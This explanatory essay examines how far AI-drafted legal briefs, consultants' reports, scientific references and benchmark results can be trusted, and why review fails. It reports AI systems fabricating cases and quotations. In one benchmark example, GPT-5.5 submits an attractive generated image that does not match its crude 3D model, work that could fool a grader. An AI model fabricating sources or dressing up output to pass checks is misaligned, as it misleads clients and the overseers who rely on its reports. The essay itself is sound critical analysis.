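The £7,000 is a result, but a client who wants to rely on the next set of documents needs to know whether the work was good. A case can succeed even when the work is poor. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who keeps a database of court documents containing fabrications, says that some lawyers have won despite the fabrications "because they were right on the merits".

The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a case close to this. A lawyer in Louisiana used Claude to write a motion asking the court to exclude evidence from a personal injury case. A law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven more quotations that were absent from the decisions cited or misrepresented them. He fined the lawyer $1,000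 and sent him on a course, but also granted at least part of the motion. A success report about that motion could truthfully have said that a lawyer used AI to write it and the court agreed with some of it.

Sometimes nobody judges the work. Rafal Goral received a £100 parking charge in Cornwall after he took 16 minutes to pay, and by 2026 the demand had grown to about £300. He used ChatGPT to help write his replies and a defence for the court. A few weeks before the hearing, he learned by email that the case was closed and the charge cancelled, according to UNN's *A man won a three-year dispute over a parking fine* (2026). The defence may have persuaded the company to give up. The company may instead have decided that £300 wasn't worth a day in court, in which case a poor defence would have worked equally well.

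A litigant can also lose despite good work. If the judge in Wandsworth had believed the other side's witnesses, Camal Taquidir would have lost with the same documents.

### A diagnosis after 17 doctors

In September 2023, the American television programme *Today* reported on a boy called Alex, who had seen 17 doctors in three years about chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT line by line, and added that he wouldn't sit cross-legged. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which surrounding tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it as the child grows. She took the idea to a neurosurgeon, who confirmed it from the scans, and Alex had an operation.

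This is better evidence than the win at Wandsworth in one respect, because the neurosurgeon assessed the diagnosis itself. That gives us good reason to think that ChatGPT was right and that Alex didn't just happen to get better. His mother wasn't selling anything either.

But the denominator, the number of parents who asked, is missing here too. Suppose that 100,000 parents of children with unexplained symptoms ask a chatbot for a diagnosis. If it is right for one child in ten, 10,000 families will have a story like this. Even if it is right for only one in a thousand, 100 families will, and one is enough for a television programme. Parents who spent months pursuing a wrong suggestion are much less likely to appear on television. The story also doesn't show whether an ordinary web search would have turned up the same condition. And because it concerns a version of ChatGPT from 2023, it is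 weak evidence about the accuracy of current models, which may be much better.

Alex's mother had expert review. The chatbot gave her a possible diagnosis, and a surgeon who could check it against the scans decided whether to operate. Even a chatbot that is right one time in ten might be worth consulting in this way, since a wrong suggestion leads to an unneeded appointment and some worry. A parent who acted on the same chatbot's diagnosis without showing it to a doctor would be wrong nine times out of ten.

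### What a single case is good for

Success stories are still useful because a single case can refute a claim that something never happens. After Wandsworth, no one can maintain that AI-drafted papers cannot survive a contested trial with lawyers on the other side, unless they limit the claim to papers that no lawyer has checked.

Suppose users of a good tool win 80% of their trials and users of a hopeless one win only 1%. A win in a randomly chosen trial would multiply the odds that the tool is good rather than hopeless by 80. Even if each tool had had ten trials and the public heard only of wins, hearing of a win would still multiply those odds by about 10, because a hopeless tool would probably have no wins to report. Success stories are therefore fairly good evidence that a tool isn't useless, but very weak evidence that it is reliable rather than mediocre, which is what a client needs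 to know before skipping expert review.

Stories also suggest what to test. Li's remarks suggest judging the trial documents separately from the advocacy, for instance by asking lawyers to grade sets of documents without knowing who or what drafted them. To find out whether the four-minute letter worked better than a standard template would have, a firm could send its own letter to a random half of a group of debtors and a template to the rest.

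For rare tasks, success stories may be the only evidence available. A hospital may see a disease once in a decade, and a lawyer may need a contract governed by laws on which nobody has tested a language model. A few stories are better than none, provided that people who rely on them ask whether they would also have heard about failures. Such stories are a reason to try the tool and have an expert check its output.

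### When a series of cases becomes evidence

A series of cases, even a short one, is evidence about reliability when it includes the failures. In the example of the two tools, a complete record of eight wins in ten trials would multiply the odds in favour of "good" by about 7, which would raise a 50% probability that the tool is good to 87%. Sixteen wins in twenty trials would raise it to 98%, and five wins in ten would lower it to about 10%. Leaving out only a few cases distorts the evidence badly. If a firm reported the eight wins but not the two losses, its record would appear to multiply the odds by 43.

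Somebody therefore has to decide which cases to include before knowing how they turned out. Garfield could take every claim that users started in a given three months, wait for all of them to finish, and publish how many debtors paid after a letter, how many settled and for what share of the debt, and how many claims went to trial and who won. An outsider should do the counting, or at least be able to check it. The record would also need a comparison group, because a win rate of 80% might be no better than what similar claimants achieve without AI.

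Garfield may already have a more useful number than any of these. Young told Thomas that a human lawyer comparatively rarely has to adjust something the system has done, and that the human in the loop may soon be "more a risk factor than a benefit". If the firm's lawyers do check every document that a language model drafts, the share they correct determines whether review is worth its cost. "Comparatively rare" could mean one document in 20 or one in 2,000. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that the lawyers have stopped reading carefully. To find out which, the firm would have to measure how many errors its lawyers miss, for example by adding documents with known mistakes to the ones they review.

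## What recorded failures show

AI's failures in court are much better documented in public than its successes, because judges write about the failures. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected these decisions in a database since April 2025. The earliest decision is from April 2023. In June 2026 the database had about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times. By 23 November the number was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

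Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. According to the database's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, he includes a case if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although he makes some exceptions at his discretion.

An entry doesn't always involve a lawyer or a punishment. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October and counted 1,492 American entries. People representing themselves accounted for 885, so most of the Americans in the database had no qualified reviewer. Lawyers accounted for 587, and only 116 of those entries recorded a professional sanction. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) attributes 64% of its confirmed and suspected cases to people representing themselves.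 Lee, a barrister, warns that such shares don't show which group makes more mistakes.

The Straits Times reports that, on Charlotin's data, specialised legal AI tools seem more reliable than ordinary chatbots, but the evidence is thin. In Vaquill's count, 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool, and nobody knows how many lawyers use each tool. If ten times as many lawyers drafted with ChatGPT as with a specialised product, ChatGPT would have ten times as many entries even if the two were equally reliable.

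### Why the count goes up and down

The database has 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to late November. Charlotin credits better models and tools for the decline. An analysis described in UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* supports him, although it has not been peer reviewed. The newest models in the analysis almost never invented a source.

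Part of the decline may not be real, because some cases reach the database late. Subtracting the third and fourth quarters from the November total leaves about 1,840 cases from before July. But the database had only about 1,600 in June, and at roughly 145 new cases a month, the rest of June can't explain the whole difference. The third-quarter figure will probably grow too. Charlotin may also be finding fewer cases because he is getting tired. He said of the work that "it's really starting to feel a bit too much", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*.

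Other changes push the count up. For example, some American courts now make a side that files AI fabrications pay its opponents for the time they spent on the filing, which gives opponents a reason to look for fakes. The count therefore depends on how often models invent things, how many people use them and how hard anyone looks, and readers can't tell from the count alone how much each contributes.

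Charlotin himself doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* makes a similar point. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides the roughly 40 million American cases filed since January 2023 by the number in the database, and gets one documented hallucination per 41,000 cases. Clio acknowledges that this counts only the hallucinations that somebody caught. The denominator is also far too large, since it includes all the cases in which nobody used AI. If AI drafted something in 5% of cases, and courts mentioned the fabrications in one of every 50 cases that had them, the rate among cases with AI drafting would be one in 41. Both assumptions are made up, and reasonable people could disagree about them by a factor of ten in either direction, so the database is compatible with almost any error rate.

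Individual cases are more informative, because court decisions often describe how the error got through.

### Three rounds of AI review

In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark dispute in New York, a lawyer relied on AI to review his brief and never checked the citations himself. The brief, which asked the court to dismiss the case, cited 60 earlier decisions. Judge Failla found that 14 of them did not exist and that the brief misattributed quotations to others. National Law Review (2026) reports that the lawyer said he found his cases through an internet search and then put the brief through three rounds of AI review.

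It isn't clear what he asked the AI to check or how many errors it removed, but three competent, independent checks would be unlikely to produce this result. If each had caught half of the invented cases, only one in eight would have survived, so the brief would have had to contain 112 of them at the start. If his account is accurate, the reviews may even have added the fake cases, since a model asked to improve a brief can insert citations. And unless the model could look cases up in a legal database, the second and third reviews would have added little because they would have repeated the first one's judgments.

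In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case of lawyers relying on AI output without checking it, the lawyers' brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When their opponents and the court challenged these, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written.

When the court ordered the lawyer in *Flycatcher* to explain the invented cases, his response contained another false citation. While the court was still considering the matter, he filed a proposed reply brief that cited one more nonexistent case, although he admitted that he could have used proper research tools through a bar library. In February 2026, Judge Failla entered judgment against his client because of his conduct. In October she ordered him to pay $38,877.59 to the opposing lawyer who had uncovered the invented cases.

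### Several partners and one brief

In the Illinois case *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, partners at the housing authority's law firm, which had roughly 440 lawyers, reviewed a post-trial brief before the firm filed it. According to Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*, a partner with eleven years' experience had used ChatGPT to write part of the brief. She knew that AI hallucinates, but told the court she hadn't understood that it could make up cases. She also knew that other partners would review her work. The lead counsel, who was one of the reviewers, said he did not consider checking the cases to be part of his final review.

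The firm knew the danger of using AI without verifying its output, since several of its lawyers, including the one who drafted the text, had published articles warning against it. An earlier policy had required approval from the firm's leadership and IT department before anyone used AI in a brief. By the time of this brief, the policy only required whoever used AI to review its output meticulously, which left the check to a partner who was relying on her colleagues.

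The opposing lawyers noticed that an important case cited in the brief seemed not to exist. The firm apologised and said that an exhaustive investigation had traced the problem to one lawyer, who had failed to verify one AI citation. The lead counsel pointed out that this was only one of 58 citations. The opposing lawyers then identified fourteen places where the brief misstated cases, including invented quotations and holdings, and found more hallucinations in two earlier filings.

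This second failure is more worrying than the first, which could be explained by a busy partner skimming a brief before a deadline. This time the firm was looking for errors, with a judge waiting for the answer, and still missed most of the ones its opponents found. The court ordered the partner to pay $10,000 and the firm $49,500, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. Both payments went to the law firm that had discovered the fakes.

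### Consultants' reports

Clients often can't judge a consultant's work themselves. In 2025, the Australian government published a review of part of its welfare compliance system, prepared by Deloitte under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a law professor with a book the professor had never written. He then found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed its use of AI, and repaid the final instalment of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed. They may well have been sound, but readers could not rely on the report's sources to check them.

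Later that year, a local news site found at least four citations to nonexistent papers in a plan for staffing the health service in Newfoundland and Labrador. The Canadian province had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for the plan. Deloitte said it had used AI only to support a small number of citations, and stood by the plan's recommendations.

GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined reports from two of Deloitte's competitors. It concluded that 16 of the 27 citations in an EY Canada report led to sources that do not exist, and that only 5 of the 45 citations in a KPMG report were correct. Hale (2026) points out in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* that the KPMG report was about AI.

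GPTZero benefits from alarm about such errors and could choose which reports to publicise, so its findings are weak evidence about the typical consultant's report. Its counts are easier to trust, since anyone can look up 27 references. But the two counts measure different things. A citation with the wrong year is incorrect even if the source exists, so some of KPMG's 40 bad citations may refer to real sources.

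### How several reviewers can amount to none

Several people handled most of these documents before an outsider found the errors. Suppose three reviewers work independently and each catches 80% of invented citations. An invented citation then gets past all three only 0.8% of the time. But if each reviewer assumes that somebody else has looked up the cases, it gets past them every time, and adding a fourth reviewer who makes the same assumption won't help.

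In Chicago, the drafter relied on the partners who would read the brief after her, and the lead counsel relied on whoever had worked on it before him to check the cases. Lawyers' working arrangements sometimes encourage this. In June 2026, The Straits Times reported that a federal judge in Mississippi, Sharion Aycock, had fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 after both sides in a civil case cited nonexistent decisions. She warned of the risk of acting as a "rubberstamp" when serving as local counsel, the lawyer who represents a client in a local court alongside lawyers from elsewhere.

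The outsiders found the errors by looking up the sources, and most had a motive to do so. The lawyers wanted to win their cases, and GPTZero wanted to sell software. They weren't necessarily better experts. Any partner in Chicago could have searched for the missing case in a few minutes.

We can therefore learn little from these failures about how well experts find errors when they really look, which needs to be tested in experiments. But the failures do show that a partner's signature is poor evidence that anyone looked. A client whose law firm promises that a partner reviews everything should ask whether the partner opens every cited case or only reads the brief for style and argument, because the firm may call either one review.

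The database also doesn't show that review usually fails, because it contains only the failures of review. When a partner looks up the citations and deletes the fakes, no judge hears about it. The law clerk in Louisiana found fabricated quotations in a first draft, but the lawyer did not read the second. If the lawyer had, the clerk's discovery would have gone unrecorded too.

### Errors that leave no record

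A lookup exposes an invented case but not a misdescribed one, and even a quick skim of the real case may not reveal the problem, as Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes. The record of errors is therefore skewed toward invented cases. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by LawDistrict of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented cases, 26% misrepresented cases and 20% false quotations. Invented cases were recorded about twice as often as misrepresented ones, but the true ratio is unknown because nobody has measured how often each is detected. If courts and opponents noticed half of all invented cases and only 5% of misrepresented ones, for example, then every 53 invented and 26 misrepresented cases on record would correspond to 106 and 520 in the filings, and misrepresentation would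 be about five times as common as invention.

Omissions and bad advice that keeps people out of court hardly appear in the record. If a chatbot wrongly tells a tenant that she has no claim against her landlord, she probably won't sue, so no judge will read the advice, and she may never learn that it was wrong.

Court filings are also among the most closely scrutinised professional documents. An opponent reads them looking for mistakes, and then a judge reads them. A will or an internal memo may go years without such scrutiny. So if nobody has compiled a list of bad wills, that is very weak evidence that AI drafts wills better than briefs.

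The bias will probably get worse as models improve. If new models stop inventing cases but still misdescribe real ones, the database will stop growing while most of the harm continues.

### Counting the failures in every paper

Fabricated citations can be counted more reliably in science than in the courts, because software can look up the references in millions of papers, whether or not anyone has complained about them. In *Fabricated citations*, a May 2026 letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues examined nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers published from 2023 through the first seven weeks of 2026. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, an online archive.

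Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an analysis that used software to search for each reference in several databases. The researchers recorded an ordinary error if the software found the reference under a different identifier from the one in the paper, and a fabrication if no database contained it. They also used AI to separate fabrications from formatting problems such as abbreviated titles.

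A software check of 97.1 million references found 4,046 fabrications in 2,810 papers. To test the software, three reviewers independently judged 500 entries without seeing its verdicts. They put its precision at 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it called fabricated were false alarms, though the reviewers agreed with each other only moderately well. The test could not measure how many fabrications the software missed.

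The same team published a second study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November, covering physics, chemistry, materials science, engineering and computer science. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) describes how the software checked 21.6 million references in 500,000 papers and flagged 1,135. Two experts examined a random 400 of these and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. In both studies, the share of papers with at least one apparent fabrication rose steeply:

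| Period | Biomedical papers | Science and engineering papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 1 in 650 |
| Early 2026 | 1 in 277 | 1 in 435 |

The *Lancet* letter also gives a rate of 56.9 per 10,000 papers for early 2026. This rate appears to count fabricated references rather than papers, since one in 277 is only 36 papers per 10,000 and some papers contain several fabricated references.

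These are real rates, which Charlotin's database can't provide, but they depend heavily on which references a study can check. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports an audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and three collections made up largely of preprints (papers posted before peer review). It estimates at least 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 alone, about 36 times as many as Topaz's team found in more than three years. Including preprints may explain some of the difference, but the *Lancet* audit also left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes. An invented paper has no identifier unless someone invents or borrows one, so the *Lancet* figures are best read as a minimum.

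Neither study by Topaz's team gives an error rate for AI. The *Lancet* letter does not establish what caused the fabrications, and it mentions paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct as well as careless use of AI. The denominator also includes papers that people wrote without AI. If a fifth of the biomedical papers in early 2026 had AI help and all the fabrications were in those, the rate among them would be about one in 55.

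A published reference has also survived whatever checks its author made. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the letter cites earlier studies in which 30–69% of the references that language models generated on biomedical subjects were fabricated. In the published papers, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated. Most researchers evidently don't paste in a chatbot's references unread, so the rate in published papers reflects people's habits as much as the models' accuracy.

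That may also explain why fabrications became more common in papers even though the newest models rarely produce them. UA.News reports that Topaz thinks wider use of language models, including older ones, is probably responsible. Papers can also take months to appear, so those published in early 2026 partly reflect the models of 2025. Both of Topaz's studies end by March 2026, so they can't show whether the rate has fallen since. Charlotin's count of court cases is highest for the quarter ending that month.

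Journals usually send papers to expert referees, who evidently did not look up every reference. Yin found that journal publication and preprint moderation catch only a fraction of the fabricated references. Software can now look up every reference, but it can't determine whether the real references in the other 276 papers support the claims that cite them. Experts would have to read a sample of papers together with their sources to find out.

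## Published tests of AI work against experts

In a published test, testers choose the tasks before they know how the AI will perform, grade every answer, and publish their methods and error rates so that others can check them. Readers can then see how many tasks the AI attempted in total, which success stories and court decisions don't show.

### How a test is built

Testers can take tasks from past jobs or ask professionals to invent them. To tell good work from bad, they can have experts write a reference answer to each task in advance, or have graders compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. Most tests include a human baseline, the score that professionals achieve on the same tasks, because an AI's score of 75% means little unless one knows whether a professional would get 60% or 95%. A scoring rule turns the graders' judgements into a number.

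*VLAIR*, an October 2025 report by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared four AI products with lawyers on legal research. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss wrote 200 questions about US law, with ideal answers and the sources they expected. In July, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialised products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. A US law firm supplied lawyers, who had two weeks to answer the same questions and could use any research tool without generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the anonymised answers. At least two people graded each answer, and a third checked any score of zero.

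Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, authority (whether the answer cited relevant and valid sources) for 40%, and suitability (whether a lawyer could share it with a client without changes) for 10%. Overall, the lawyers averaged 69% and the AI products averaged between 74% and 78%. LawSites, a blog about legal technology, reported that on accuracy alone the AI products averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%.

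### What a score of 78% leaves out

Because graders could give partial credit, a score of 78% might mean that 22 of every 100 answers were worthless or that all 100 lacked some detail. Under the scoring weights, an answer that misstated the law but cited relevant sources and read well could earn up to 50%, while a correct answer with no sources could earn up to 60%. Despite the similar scores, a client who relied on the first answer could lose her case.

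The lawyers and the AI products also seem to have lost marks in different ways. The lawyers had a lower average but fewer scores of zero. Vals AI thinks the lawyers lost marks by writing short answers that left out parts of the reference answer. Such omissions may be harmless, whereas an answer that scores zero is usually wrong or useless. Some of the AI products' zeros were probably harmless too, because technical faults stopped Counsel Stack from answering four questions and Midpage from answering three, and a client who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere. But the averages don't show how often a product was confidently wrong.

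Some of the report's figures are hard to reconcile. Vals AI found that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, while the lawyers led by an average of 9 points where they were ahead. Even if the lawyers led on all 50 remaining questions, these margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead overall, but the actual gap was 5 to 9 points. Vals AI must have calculated the margins differently, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

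### Who took the test

The three largest AI legal research platforms are missing from the results. LawSites reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not opt in, and that vLex agreed to take part but withdrew before publication. A vLex spokesperson said the test was not designed for enterprise AI tools. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* also notes the market leaders' absence.

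Vals AI lets any vendor withdraw its product before publication. This may be necessary to get vendors to cooperate, but it means that bad results can go unpublished. The range of 74% to 78% covers only the four products whose vendors allowed publication. Vals AI also discloses that it has a customer relationship with at least one participant. Blind grading and questions from outside law firms make biased scores less likely, but they don't correct for the omission of withdrawn products.

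### Legal tools before and since

An earlier Stanford study, *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues, also tested commercial legal research tools. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) reports that the tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers to between 17% and 33% of questions. A study before Stanford's found that general-purpose models had error rates of 58% to 82% on questions about case law. The American Bar Association was already citing the Stanford study in 2024, so the study's figures describe old products.

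*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) provides newer measurements. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents and passes relevant extracts to a model, which writes the answer. The researchers tested eight such systems, which combined two search methods with four models, on 317 questions about the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and Luxembourg's civil code. They divided each answer into separate claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if the evidence contradicted it or did not support it.

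The share of answers with at least one such claim ranged from 8% to 48%. Most of these answers contained only one. To see whether the results would hold elsewhere, the researchers then tested six of the systems on 142 new questions from an independent legal expert. The following table shows the share of answers with a hallucinated claim for three of them:

| System | GDPR, original questions | GDPR, new questions | Civil code, original questions | Civil code, new questions |
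|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with keyword search | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4 with search by meaning | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 8B with search by meaning | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends held up. That is roughly true of the comparison between the GPT models and Llama, a much smaller model. But based on the original test, a firm that wanted answers about the civil code would have chosen GPT-5 with keyword search, and about a third of that system's answers to the new questions contained a hallucinated claim.

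The change was even larger for questions with a false premise, such as one that assumes the GDPR requires companies to file their assessments in a public registry. GPT-5 with keyword search hallucinated on none of the 13 such questions in the original set, but on about 31% of the new ones. A system that hallucinates 31% of the time would answer 13 questions without a hallucination less than 1% of the time, so the new questions were probably harder for it.

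These percentages call for some caution, because an unsupported claim may still be true and the researchers built the systems themselves instead of testing commercial products. Two of the paper's figures also conflict. It reports that 16.6% of the answers from GPT-5 with keyword search on the original civil code questions contained a contradicted claim, but that only 8.3% contained a claim of either kind. By the paper's definitions, the first share can't exceed the second.

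### From 4% to 74%

Other tests cover a much wider range of work, and their scores vary greatly. *GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), uses tasks collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie. At the launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied on 47% of tasks, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*.

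The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on projects that freelancers had completed for paying clients. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compare these two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor. Their figures are from February 2026:

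| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, devised by experts | 480, devised by experts | 240, from real projects |
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video and other visual work |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Grading | Experts compare AI and human work | A model applies a list of criteria | Experts compare AI and human work |
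| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The kind of work seems to affect scores more than the length of the task. Models score much lower on APEX-Agents than on GDPval, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows that models do no worse on Remote Labor Index projects that took freelancers longer. GDPval tasks mostly involve producing documents and spreadsheets, which language models handle well, and the model gets only the information it needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant files, and its makers revised tasks to make them harder for models. Remote Labor Index projects involve producing things like 3D models and animations, which require professional software that AI agents still use clumsily.

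Scores also depend on the agents' set-up. Early runs of the Remote Labor Index gave agents one hour and little relevant software. Agents now get up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. With these changes and newer models, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give the later score as 16.1%. Some of the improvement presumably comes from the better set-up.

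The 74% on GDPval dates from February 2026, and newer models may well score higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GDPval tasks on newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, but Brand and Burnham explain that its version compares models only with one another, not with the human work.

The 74% and 15.8% figures are little help in judging whether to trust an AI-produced will or prescription. GDPval also measures experts' preferences, which can differ from correctness. An expert may prefer the AI's contract only because the human's is worse.

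### Graders who can be fooled

One of the freelance projects required a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced an attractive picture, but it used an image generator instead of rendering the picture from the 3D model, which was crude and malformed. An evaluator would have had to open the 3D file to notice the problem.

The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it adjusted to match human verdicts on four earlier systems and then applied to two newer ones. The human evaluators accepted 6.3% of GPT-5.5's projects and 8.3% of Opus 4.8's, while the AI judge accepted 17.9% and 18.8%. The judge still ranked the models broadly correctly, so it may be useful for tracking progress. But a client deciding whether a piece of work is good enough needs the absolute figure, and the judge was most wrong about the newest models,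 whose work presumably looks the most convincing.

### Medical scores that ignore a wrong dose

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, many medical tests use rubrics. Doctors or a model write criteria for each question, such as telling the patient to seek urgent care, and a language model checks whether the answer meets them.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested rubrics used to grade AI answers. They took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to questions from three medical tests, and had another model plant one error in a copy of each. The 13 types of error included fabricated evidence, wrong doses and missed contraindications. The researchers graded both versions with the test's own rubric. To check that the errors mattered, they showed 117 pairs to 12 reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, who judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would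 change the diagnosis or treatment.

On all three tests, the most common outcome was a tie. The researchers summarised the results by taking the share of pairs in which the original scored higher and adding half the share of ties:

score = P(original higher) + ½ × P(tie)

A rubric that always scored the original above the damaged version would get 1, and one that couldn't distinguish them would get 0.5. HealthBench did best of the three tests, with 0.599. It would get about that result if, for example, its rubric scored the original higher in 30% of pairs, the damaged version higher in 10%, and both the same in the other 60%. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no visible difference to the version's score.

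Rubrics miss such errors because their writers can list only the points they expect to matter. A doctor writing a rubric for a question about chest pain will probably include a criterion about urgency, so an answer that tells the patient to wait will lose marks. She is much less likely to include a criterion for every dose the answer might mention. The reviewers agreed that wrong doses could change treatment, but the rubrics were especially poor at detecting them.

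Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. With an added criterion about fabricated evidence, the grader caught 91% of the planted fabrications, but it also flagged real studies as fake, particularly those published after its training data ended. A program that searched for evidence on each claim caught about 78% of the planted errors in 380 pairs of answers that had tied under the rubric. It also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the flags may have been correct.

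The study shows that a high rubric score is weak evidence that a medical answer contains no dangerous error. It doesn't show how many errors current models' medical answers contain, because models may make different errors from the ones the researchers planted. Reference answers can create a similar problem. Vals AI gave its graders reference answers so they wouldn't have to research each question, so a grader could miss a mistake about something the reference answer didn't cover.

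### Why beating the experts is not enough

Even a perfectly graded test may make the wrong comparison. Vals AI compared lawyers working alone with AI products working alone, but a firm thinking of dropping review needs to compare AI work with and without a lawyer's review.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 of 100 questions and a lawyer on 29. If their mistakes are unrelated, she knows the right answer to about 14 of the 20 questions the AI got wrong, so her review could correct some of its errors even though she is less accurate. But she is also wrong on about 23 of the 80 questions the AI got right, so her review could do harm if she always replaced its answers with her own. Whether her review helps depends on how well she can tell which answer is right when she sees both, which the Vals test did not measure.

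An AI system can also score higher than experts on average but make costlier errors. Suppose lawyers make 100 errors in 1,000 answers and each costs the client $1,000, for a total loss of $100,000. An AI system makes 50 errors on the same questions, but five of them cost $50,000 each and the rest $1,000 each. Its total loss is $295,000, nearly three times the lawyers' total.

Test questions are often tidier than real ones. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) point out that legal tests use questions lawyers have prepared, with the relevant facts in order and the irrelevant ones removed. People without a lawyer bury important facts in long stories, omit others and start from mistaken ideas about the law. Lou and Shin cite a study in which models given incomplete requests assumed the missing facts without saying so 41% of the time. When Lou and Shin altered law exam questions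 to resemble what lay people write, three models did worse. A tool that outperforms lawyers on prepared questions may therefore do badly for the clients who have the most reason to use it without a lawyer.

A model's score will also overstate how it does on new work if the model has seen the tasks or their answers in training or can find them online, a problem called contamination. Vals AI did not show vendors its questions, and only 10 of the Remote Labor Index's 240 projects have been published. GDPval has 220 public tasks, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of its tasks assume a date that has passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier now that the period is over.

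Test results also go out of date. The Vals report describes the products of July 2025, and Williams notes that even an unchanged tool can start giving wrong answers when the law changes.

Vendors can distort a test they fund or control at every stage, from choosing the tasks to deciding whether to publish. Their tests can still be informative. OpenAI built GDPval, but when the test launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 beat OpenAI's GPT-5 by about eight points. This is some evidence that the grading was honest, since a company that had rigged the test would presumably have put itself first.

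It can still make sense to use a tool that outperforms experts. Williams cites an estimate that low-income Americans get no help or too little help with 92% of their civil legal problems. For many of them, the alternative to unreviewed AI advice is no advice. A good test result gives them a reason to try the tool if the testers used questions like theirs and the advice wouldn't leave them worse off than having none.

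### Rules that ask for missing evidence

Williams, who works at a New York appellate court and the University at Buffalo, argues that reliance on legal AI should depend on measured performance. Lawyers' rules already seem to be based on this idea. The American Bar Association's 2024 opinion lets a lawyer check an AI tool's output less thoroughly when earlier testing gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Under a model rule that New York judges have been able to adopt since June 2026, users are expected to understand each tool's capabilities and limitations.

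To follow such rules, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely someone is to catch them. According to Williams, existing studies measure only how often tools fail, and only for a few tools at one point in time. New York's official guidance repeatedly calls for error rates and independent tests that don't exist.

Courts and bar associations have instead prescribed procedures such as training, checklists, written policies and human review. Williams describes the Mississippi case *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written rules required lawyers to check AI output independently. He accepts that human review catches some errors, but objects to treating a record that a review happened as evidence that the tool is reliable or the review effective.

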